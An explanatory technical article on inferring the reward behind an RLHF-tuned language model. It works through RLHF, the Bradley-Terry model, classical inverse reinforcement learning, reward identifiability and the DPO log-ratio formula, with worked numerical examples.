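# Recovering the reward behind an RLHF-tuned language model with inverse reinforcement learning

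## Background: training a language model on a reward, and asking the question in reverse

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any answer a single score, the reward. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT. According to Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book (2026), Anthropic also used versions of it for Claude, and Meta for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

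Developers usually keep the reward private. Outsiders can study the finished language model and, if the developer has released it, the version RLHF started from. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older family of methods from robotics and control, infers a reward from an agent's behaviour. Applied to a language model, these methods look for a reward that would explain the change between the model before RLHF and the same model after it. Research papers call the earlier version the reference, baseline or base model and the later one the expert, though "before model" and "after model" are plainer.

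### A language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the agent's sequence of states and actions.

A language model is a policy in this sense even before any reinforcement learning. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. In an example from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025), the state is the prompt "The color of the sky", the action is the token "is", and the new state is "The color of the sky is". The next action is "blue". The process stops when the model produces a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. Because each action only adds a token to the text,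 the state and action determine the next state exactly, whereas a robot's next position depends on physics that its designer may know only roughly. The trajectory is the prompt followed by the tokens of the response, and *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) uses "trajectory" and "response" as synonyms.

In the one-step view, the prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and the episode then ends. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where each pull gives one payout.

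Both views describe the same probabilities. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ a response made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, then

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The log-probability of the response is therefore the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a researcher can move from the token view to the whole-response view by adding these terms.

The one-step view suits human judgement because people read a whole answer and say whether they like it. The reward needs only one number, $r(x,y)$, and nobody has to decide which word earned it. The log-ratio formula of 2023 also follows in a few lines of algebra. The drawback is that each possible response is a separate action, so the set of actions is enormous. The simplest tasks in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used continuations of 24 tokens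 from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows roughly $10^{113}$ different actions. Any estimate therefore has to rely on a sample of responses.

The token view lets us ask where in a response the model made a good or bad choice. It also connects language models to classical inverse reinforcement learning methods, which were designed for sequences of states and actions.

Standard RLHF mixes the two views. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out that it learns its reward in the one-step view and applies it only at the last token, while the training algorithm estimates values and makes its updates token by token. They call this "an interesting contradiction". Because the reward model gives no reward to the tokens before the last one, a recovered reward that assigns a value to each token is a reconstruction, not a copy of rewards used in training. It may still be useful.

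### RLHF in order

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented early recipe, which was used to build InstructGPT from OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. They first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting supervised model is the "before" model. Starting the comparison from raw GPT-3 would mix the effect of the reward with the effect of the written examples.

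The contractors then ranked responses. For each of some 33,000 prompts they put between four and nine responses in order, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. To turn pairs into scores the team used the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

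Here $y_w$ is the response that the person chose and $y_l$ the other one. The reward model is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number in place of token probabilities. Training adjusts it to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the two responses score the same, the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores one point higher, the chance rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. A three-point lead gives a 95% chance and a loss of 0.05. If the model scores the chosen response three points lower, the loss is 3.05, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

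Training the reward model uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to both scores has no effect, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. An RLHF reward therefore has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose one, and shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

In the last stage the language model answers new prompts (about 31,000 in the case of InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model. The aim is to maximise

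$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{before}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the expected reward over the prompts $D$. The second is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and here it is the average, over responses that the model in training now gives, of

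$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)},$$

which is the log-ratio of that response. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Suppose training has made some response four times as likely as it was. Its log-ratio is then 1.39. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries of news articles, the response pays a penalty of 0.14 reward points. At $\beta = 0.03$, which they used for Reddit posts, it pays 0.04. In token-level implementations, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the reward usually arrives at the end of the response and the penalty is spread over the tokens.

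Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety in the output and keeps the language model near the kind of text on which the reward model gives sensible scores. In their style tasks, the penalty was also meant to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the human judges assessed only how positive or vivid a continuation was. The reward alone would have led to gibberish. For the inverse question, this means that the after model's coherence doesn't show that the reward favored coherence. The before model already wrote coherently, and the penalty preserved that.

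Under this formula, doubling both the reward and $\beta$ leaves the best policy unchanged. An observer who sees only the model's behaviour therefore cannot work out the scale of the reward without knowing $\beta$.

Real training runs can also include terms that the formula leaves out. Ouyang and colleagues trained the main InstructGPT models with an added term that favoured accurate prediction of text from GPT-3's original training data, because RLHF alone had lowered scores on some public benchmarks. This term, which was not part of the reward model, caused some of the difference between the models before and after training.

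### The forward and the inverse estimate

Forward reward modelling fits a score to people's judgements so that training can use it. The inverse problem is to recover a reward from the model that training produces. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in the terms of the classical literature, with the RLHF-tuned model as the expert, its texts as the expert's trajectories, and the texts of the model before tuning as the inferior alternatives.

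| | Forward reward modelling | The inverse question |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Responses to the same prompt, with people's choices among them | Responses of the before and after models to the same prompts, or the probabilities the two models give them |
| What it estimates | What the people judging would prefer | A reward that would account for the change from the before model to the after model |
| When | Before the reinforcement learning, which needs the result | Afterwards, on a finished model |
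| Errors that enter | Disagreement and shortcuts among the judges; poor fit of the reward model | Chance and incomplete optimisation in training; training terms outside the reward; too few samples; wrong assumptions about how the policy follows from the reward |

The forward process of learning a reward from human preferences has large errors. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some of these contractors. The models predicted those contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of contractors left out of the training with 69.6% accuracy.

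Labellers also take shortcuts. Ziegler and colleagues told labellers on their summarisation tasks to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, but did not mention copying. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones on 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. The team's explanation is that copied sentences are usually true and copying is quick to check.

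A good inverse method should reproduce a flaw of this kind. If the training reward favoured copying and the language model learned to copy, then a recovered reward that favours copying is correct, even if it isn't what the designers wanted. Much of the practical interest in the inverse question comes from cases like this, where nobody wrote the preference down.

The two estimates can also differ even when both methods work correctly. A reward model may give very high scores to a kind of response that the before model almost never produces. Training uses responses sampled from the language model, so it may never include one of these. The reward model's preference then doesn't affect the language model's behaviour, and comparing the before and after models will not reveal it. A high $\beta$ can have a similar effect by penalizing movement away from the before model too heavily.

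The tuned model also depends on parts of its training other than the reward, such as the random seed. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same KL coefficient $\beta$ but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the original model. An observer given two such models could well infer two different rewards, even though both models were trained on the same one.

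The same team also tested how close training comes to the highest reward attainable at a given distance from the before model. They could estimate this maximum because they used a reward they knew exactly, a classifier trained on Amazon reviews that scored how positive a text was. After two million sampled continuations, the amount used in their main experiments, the trained policies fell significantly short of the maximum, although longer training largely closed the gap. An inverse method that assumes the after model is optimal will attribute any such shortfall to the reward.

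### One pair, two labels

The same loss can be used for both estimates, so the mathematics does not force them to differ. In an invented example, the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a white shirt?" The before model produces response A, "Blot it, rinse it in cold water, then wash it with a little detergent." The after model produces response B, "Great question! Wine stains can be tricky, and there are many methods you could try." A person who compares them prefers A.

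Suppose a scoring model currently gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 0.2. In forward reward modelling, the label comes from the person's preference, so A is the winner and the Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(0.8) = 0.37$. In the inverse case, the label depends on which model wrote each response, so B is the winner and the same scores give a loss of $-\log\sigma(-0.8) = 1.17$. Further fitting widens the gap between the scores in the forward case, while in the inverse case it lowers A's score and raises B's until B's is higher.

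After training on many pairs, the forward scores predict which response people choose. The inverse scores predict which of the two models a response came from. With unlimited data and a flexible enough scoring model, they converge to the log-ratio, up to a constant for each prompt. If B's cheerful opening is typical of the tuned model, it will raise B's inverse score whether or not anyone likes it. We can't tell from the score whether the reward model favoured such openings or they were an accident of the training run.

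Some methods label responses by more than which model wrote them. Joselowitz and colleagues, who studied models trained to avoid toxic language, pair a non-toxic response from the model after training with a toxic one from the model before training. Their label therefore also depends on toxicity, which requires outside knowledge of what the training was for. They also replace the Bradley-Terry loss with one that grows in proportion to the score difference and is twice as steep when the toxic response has the higher score.

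### Three uses of one name

Most work on "inverse reinforcement learning" and "language models" is about inferring a reward from data about people, not recovering one from a tuned model. Sun and van der Schaar's survey applies the term to ordinary RLHF. They argue that text generation has every component of a standard decision problem except the reward. The rules of a game determine who won, but no comparable rules determine whether a paragraph was helpful, so the reward has to be inferred from such data. They call this inverse reinforcement learning, and also apply the term to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, likewise use the term for finding the reward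 function hidden in human preference data.

This usage is defensible, but it changes whose reward is under study. In Sun and van der Schaar's sense, the evidence comes from people, and developers then train the language model. When researchers compare a model before and after training, the evidence comes from the model, and they do not observe the people who labelled the data. Lambert's RLHF Book takes a middle position. It describes reward modelling as closely related to inverse reinforcement learning and says the two address the same high-level problem, but notes that their implementation and focus differ so much that they often count as separate fields.

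Sun and van der Schaar's survey draws a distinction that holds for either usage. Imitation learning copies an expert's behaviour directly, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that, when maximised, would lead to that behaviour. For language models, this suggests a retraining test, in which we train the before model on the recovered reward and see whether it comes to behave like the after model.

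Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, use "inverse alignment problem" for a different problem, improving a reward model while the language model and the human preference data stay fixed. They pause RLHF, have the language model answer the prompts in the preference data, and keep the human comparisons whose responses most resemble its answers. They then fine-tune the reward model on that subset, about 2,000 of roughly 75,000 records, and resume RLHF.

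They tested the idea on GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters), with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judging which answers were more helpful. After two rounds, their four variants won between 53% and 59% of comparisons with an ordinary run on 2,000 records. Against a run on all 75,000 records, two variants won 55% and two won 41%. The language model's behaviour determines which human judgements count, but all the labels still come from people, and the method is not meant to recover the reward used in an earlier training run.

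## Inverse reinforcement learning before language models

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of working out which reward an agent is maximising by watching it act, assuming that it acts optimally and that we know how each of its actions changes its state. They wanted to use the solution to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what natural systems optimise.

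"Optimal" here means that no other policy collects a higher expected sum of rewards. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. For a finite number of states, Ng and Russell derived an exact condition. Write $a_1$ for the action that the expert takes in each state, $P_{a_1}$ for the table of transition probabilities under that action, and $P_a$ for the table under some other action $a$. The reward $R$ is a list with one number per state. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

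$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{in every state.}$$

$(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the value of each state, or the discounted reward the agent will collect from there by following the expert's policy. The left side is then the expected value after the expert's action minus the expected value after the alternative. The condition rules out any single deviation that leads, on average, to a better state.

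A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the inequality, as does any other constant reward, because every policy earns the same and is therefore optimal. Such a reward fits a chess grandmaster and a player who moves at random equally well. Ng and Russell therefore added a preference for rewards under which single-step departures from the expert's policy reduce value the most. This preference selects a reward, but it comes from the analyst, not from the agent's behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that Russell recognised in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

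### Maximum margin

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from highway driving. A driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and much else. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but did not believe they could write down the weights. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, so that only the weights $w$ are unknown. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it accumulates on average:

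$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \;\Big|\; \pi\Big].$$

The expected discounted reward of the policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same amount whatever the weights are, so an apprentice who matches the expert's totals performs as well as the expert. The algorithm works towards that match in a loop:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
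2. Find the weights (a vector of length at most 1) under which the expert beats the best of the policies found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the optimal policy for these weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Each wrong guess at the reward produces a policy that reveals what the guess left out. In an invented example with two features, speed and safe distance, the expert's totals are (3, 1) and the starting policy's are (1, 1). The two differ only in speed, so the first guess puts all the weight on speed, with a margin of 2. The optimal driver for that reward goes fast and tailgates, with totals of (4, 0). The weights now have to separate the expert from both policies. The best choice is about 0.32 on speed and 0.95 on distance, which reduces the margin to 0.63.

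Abbeel and Ng point out that step 2 is the same computation as training a support vector machine, a standard classifier, with the expert labelled +1 and all earlier policies labelled −1. The labels mark the source of the behaviour, as they do when a scoring model learns to tell an after model's texts from a before model's.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop terminates and that the number of expert trajectories it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They guarantee the learned policy's performance, but note that the algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". They generated the true reward themselves in their grid-world experiments, so they could have compared the learned weights with the true ones. Instead, they measured how closely the learned policies matched the expert's feature expectations and total reward.

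In 2006 Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich turned the margin idea into a single optimisation problem, with a loss that measures how far the learned policy disagrees with the demonstrations. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues objected that the method struggles when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. This happens often, because real demonstrators make mistakes and the features rarely capture everything they respond to. A language model that samples its answers poses a related problem, because it gives different answers to the same prompt and they can't all be the unique best one.

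### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues also found matching feature totals too loose as a goal, since many different policies and mixtures of policies have the same totals. They chose among them by entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Of all the distributions over paths that match the expert's feature totals, theirs is the most even. Where each action has a certain outcome, this gives a path $\zeta$ with feature totals $f_\zeta$ the probability

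$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta \cdot f_{\zeta'}},$$

where $\theta$ holds the reward weights and $\theta \cdot f_\zeta$ is the total reward of the path. Paths with equal reward are equally likely. A path with one more point of reward is 2.7 times as likely, and one with three more points is 20 times as likely. Mistakes no longer break the method, because a worse path is merely less probable. The zero reward also loses its privilege: it makes all paths equally likely, so any regular preference in the data counts against it.

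To fit the weights, the analyst compares the feature totals in the data with the totals that the current weights predict. If drivers use motorways more than predicted, the weight on motorways goes up. The predicted totals are hard to compute because they depend on $Z(\theta)$, a sum over every possible path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. With three ways to continue at each of 20 junctions, there are about 3.5 billion paths.

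On a road map, Ziebart and colleagues avoid summing over every route separately because many routes pass through the same junction. They work backwards from the possible end points and do the calculation once per junction, for all the routes that share it. This does not work for text, because the state is the whole text so far and two different openings never arrive at the same state. Applying the formula to a language model therefore requires avoiding the sum or estimating it from samples.

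The first large test used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. Ziebart and colleagues described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and summed over a limited class of reasonably good routes to save computing time. They then predicted 7,403 other trips from their start and destination. The predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 75.3% for the maximum-margin method of Ratliff's team and 72.4% for a rule that always picks the fastest route. Nobody knows what reward the drivers were maximising, so Ziebart and colleagues could score their predictions of behaviour but not the reward they recovered.

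The same study compared maximum entropy with Boltzmann rationality, another model of imperfect choice. Ramachandran and Amir had used this model in 2007 for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which returns a probability distribution over rewards. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses one action at a time, with a probability that depends on the best outcome that can follow. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road, a Boltzmann-rational driver picks each first road half the time, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Under maximum entropy, each route gets a third. A later version called maximum causal entropy extends Ziebart's approach to environments where actions have chance outcomes.

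### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour alone

Even after the zero reward is excluded, many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Doubling every reward doubles each policy's return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Adding a constant to the reward at every step also preserves the ranking in a task that never ends. If the agent can end the episode, however, adding a positive constant can change the ranking because it gives the agent an incentive to continue. For text, adding a constant to the reward for a whole response is therefore harmless, but adding a positive constant to the reward for every token favours long responses.

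Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, with zero for terminal states. Then change the reward of each transition from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ never changes which policies are optimal. For example, suppose an agent in state A or B can stay or move at each step, and earns 1 point whenever a step ends in B. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = 10$.

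| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | 1 | 10 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −10 |

On their own, the two columns describe different goals. The original reward favors being in B, while the shaped reward favors arriving there, penalizes leaving and gives nothing for staying. But an agent that starts in A, moves to B and stays there earns a discounted total of 10 under both. If it starts in B and stays, it earns 10 under the original reward and 0 under the shaped one. If it starts in B, leaves, then immediately returns and stays, it earns 9 under the original and −1 under the shaped one. Shaping subtracts exactly 10 from the total for every trajectory that starts in B and nothing from those that start in A, so it can't affect the agent's choices in either state. This is because the gain from reaching a state with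 a high potential is cancelled at the next step.

In a language model, a potential function can assign any number to any unfinished response, so shaping can move credit between tokens almost freely without changing which responses are best. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't determine which tokens earned the reward, even if the recovered reward gives each token a score.

### What each kind of evidence fixes

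How much ambiguity about the reward remains depends on the type of data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much remains for a range of data sources. They assume unlimited data and an agent or judge who behaves exactly as the method supposes, so their results are limits that no algorithm can overcome by collecting more data of the same kind.

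| Evidence | What remains open about the reward |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Every change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The action probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy agent | Shaping, and how the reward of an action is split among its chance outcomes |
| Trajectories of such an agent | The same, and any reward on transitions that the agent can never reach |
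| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and any reward on unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Only rewards on impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least everything left open by noisy comparisons of them, and the scale |

Noise in choices helps identify the reward. If a judge errs more often when two trajectories are close in reward, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the error rate reveals how much better one is, whereas a judge who never errs reveals only which is better. Similarly, a Boltzmann-rational agent shows how much better the best action is, while an optimal agent shows only which action is best. Language models suit this kind of inference because they assign some probability to every token. However, the theorems assume that the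 amount of noise is known. Otherwise the reward's scale can't be determined, as in RLHF when an observer doesn't know $\beta$.

Text generation also removes one of the ambiguities in the table. Adding a token has only one possible result, so a reward can't be split among chance outcomes. The ambiguities from shaping and unreachable transitions remain. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of an unreachable state is a prompt missing from the sample.

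Comparisons in ordinary RLHF leave the reward slightly less determined than the table shows, because a different constant can be added to each prompt's scores without changing the comparisons.

Whether this matters depends on how the recovered reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues show that most of these sources are good enough for finding an optimal policy in the same environment, because all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same optimal policies. This also limits what the retraining test can show. An agent trained on the shaped reward in the two-state example would go to B and stay there, just like one trained on the original. Passing the test therefore shows that the recovered reward belongs to the right family, but not which member of that family the developer used.

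The problem is worse when the environment changes. If the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, a reward that fits all the old data can give that action any expected reward in the new environment. This theorem doesn't apply to language models, because their transitions never change. However, Skalse and colleagues point out that when the agent reaches very different states, the learned reward there mostly reflects the built-in tendencies of the learning algorithm. This does apply to language models, so it should hold for a reward recovered from customer-service chats and then applied to medical questions.

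Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources narrows the set of possible rewards further than either does alone, when neither source's ambiguity contains the other's. They also found that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so they recommend using data from several environments instead.

### A wrong assumption about the agent

All of these results depend on knowing how the agent turns reward into behaviour. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or exactly Boltzmann-rational, and they leave the consequences to further work. Skalse and Abate studied these consequences in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

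Some wrong assumptions do little harm. In both the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models, behaviour depends only on the reward multiplied by a number that sets how consistently the agent picks the better action. An observer who assumes twice the true value of that number will infer rewards that are half the true size but in the right order.

Other mistakes lead an observer to infer preferences that don't exist. Suppose a driver follows the maximum-entropy model and takes each of three equally good routes a third of the time. If two of the routes start on the same road, the driver takes that road on two trips out of three. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality expects an even split between the two first roads, so they will conclude that the shared road leads to something better, by about 0.7 points, and more data will make them more confident in this error.

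Assuming the wrong discount factor can even reverse the inferred order of two rewards. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 chooses between 1 point now and 1.5 points one step later. The later reward is worth only 0.75 points now, so the agent leans towards the immediate one. An observer who knows the immediate reward but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will estimate the later reward at 0.75 / 0.9, or about 0.83 points, and wrongly conclude that it is the smaller of the two. An observer who assumes nothing about how the agent plans cannot separate its goals from its way of pursuing them.

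The corresponding mistake with an RLHF-tuned model is to assume that training reached the best possible policy. Ziegler and colleagues' main runs did not reach it.

### Explaining a change

The classical methods start with a single agent, and the analyst has to supply a baseline for comparison. Abbeel and Ng began with an arbitrary policy, and Ziebart and colleagues compared the drivers with a uniform distribution over all routes. If we applied either method to an RLHF-tuned model on its own, most of the recovered reward would explain the grammatical writing that the model learned before RLHF.

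With a language model, we may also have the policy from which training started, as Joselowitz and colleagues did. The reward then has to explain only how the trained model differs from the starting policy. A reward of zero everywhere cannot explain any difference, because under a KL penalty the optimal policy for that reward is the starting policy.

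## 2023: the reward implied by two models' probabilities

When RLHF with a KL penalty reaches its optimum, a short formula gives the reward behind it using only the probabilities that the models before and after RLHF assign to a response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used this formula to train language models on people's preferences with less compute. The same algebra applies to auditing finished models, although that was not the paper's purpose.

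### From a reward to a model and back

Take one prompt $x$ and suppose that we know the reward $r(x,y)$ of every response. RLHF looks for the probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

The solution takes four steps, with natural logarithms throughout.

1. Divide by $-\beta$. The task is now to minimise the average of $\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{before}}} - \frac{r}{\beta}$.
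2. Write $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$, so that the two terms merge into $\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{before}}\, e^{r/\beta}}$.
3. The products $\pi_{\text{before}}\, e^{r/\beta}$ don't generally add up to 1 over all responses. Call their total $Z(x)$ and divide by it, which gives a proper probability distribution $\pi^*$.
4. The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The choice of $\pi$ has no effect on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$ itself.

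In full, the optimal after model is

$$\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Rafailov and colleagues credit this solution to earlier work. The solution closely resembles the maximum-entropy formula that Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi routes, except that it multiplies the exponential of the reward by the response's probability under the model before RLHF.

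The step they exploited is to solve the equation for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term is $\beta$ times the log-ratio. The second contains $Z(x)$, the sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute for real text. But $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's, and we can still compute how much better one scored than the other.

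An invented prompt with only three possible responses is small enough to check by hand.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| After-probability | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| After divided by before | 0.4 | 0.667 | 3 |
| Log-ratio | −0.916 | −0.405 | 1.099 |
| Reward at $\beta = 0.1$ | −0.092 | −0.041 | 0.110 |

To run the calculation forwards, we divide each reward by 0.1 and take the exponential, which recovers the factors 0.4, 0.667 and 3. Multiplying them by the before-probabilities gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. These already add up to 1, so $Z$ is 1 and they are exactly the after model's probabilities.

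No obvious alternative to the after model does better on these rewards. The after model has an expected reward of 0.039 and a penalty of 0.039, for a net score of zero. The before model has no penalty, but its expected reward is −0.036. A model that always gave response 3 would have an expected reward of 0.110 and a penalty of 0.161, for a net score of −0.051.

The after-probabilities alone would mislead an observer here, because the after model gives responses 1 and 2 the same probability even though response 2 has the higher reward. The before model gave response 1 a higher probability than response 2, and training removed that difference.

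The formula assumes that the before model gives every response a probability above zero and that the after model is the optimum. The second assumption is less likely to hold. In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to write positive film reviews, using a known sentiment classifier as the reward. Models trained with PPO on this true reward still achieved lower reward than models trained with DPO at the same KL distance from the before model. Such a PPO-trained model is not optimal for its training reward, so its log-ratio gives a different reward, the one for which it would have been optimal. Any two models yield a reward in this sense, even if training used none.

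### What the probabilities leave open

Adding 0.1 to all three rewards in the example multiplies each factor, and therefore $Z$, by $e^{1}$, or 2.718. The products are now 0.544, 0.544 and 1.631, and dividing them by their total of 2.718 gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 again. Adding any other constant also leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for a given $\beta$, each family of rewards that differ only in this way contains exactly one member equal to $\beta$ times a log-ratio, the one for which $Z(x)$ equals 1 on every prompt.

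The log-ratio's zero point therefore comes from this convention, not from the training reward. The original rewards might have been 5.000, 5.051 and 5.201, all of them high, and responses 1 and 2 would still have negative log-ratios because they lost probability to response 3. An auditor also cannot use log-ratios to tell whether the reward model gave higher scores on cooking questions than on legal ones.

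The average log-ratio over the before model's own responses equals minus the KL divergence from the before model to the after model, so it is negative whenever the two models differ. In the example it is −0.360. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues use this identity to explain a result that had puzzled practitioners. Developers often create the before model by training it to imitate the responses that people preferred. During the preference training that follows, the log-ratios of both preferred and rejected responses fall on average, while the gap between them widens. An auditor who read a negative log-ratio as disapproval would wrongly conclude that training had punished the responses people preferred.

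The other ambiguity is scale. If $\beta$ is 0.2 and the rewards are −0.183, −0.081 and 0.220, every $r/\beta$ is the same as before, and so is the after model. The DPO experiments used a $\beta$ of 0.1 by default but 0.5 for summaries of Reddit posts. With the log-ratios in the example, response 3's reward is higher than response 1's by 0.20 points if $\beta$ is 0.1 and by 1.01 points if it is 0.5. An auditor who does not know $\beta$ can recover the order of the responses and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but not the size of any gap in points.

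### Direct Preference Optimization

DPO puts the inverted formula inside the Bradley-Terry model. That model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the unknown $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels and the training loss for one comparison becomes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

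Every quantity in this expression is a probability from one of two language models. The developer can train $\pi$ directly on the human comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model or sampling new responses during training. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the current log-ratios rank the two responses in the wrong order. When the team removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate into repeating words.

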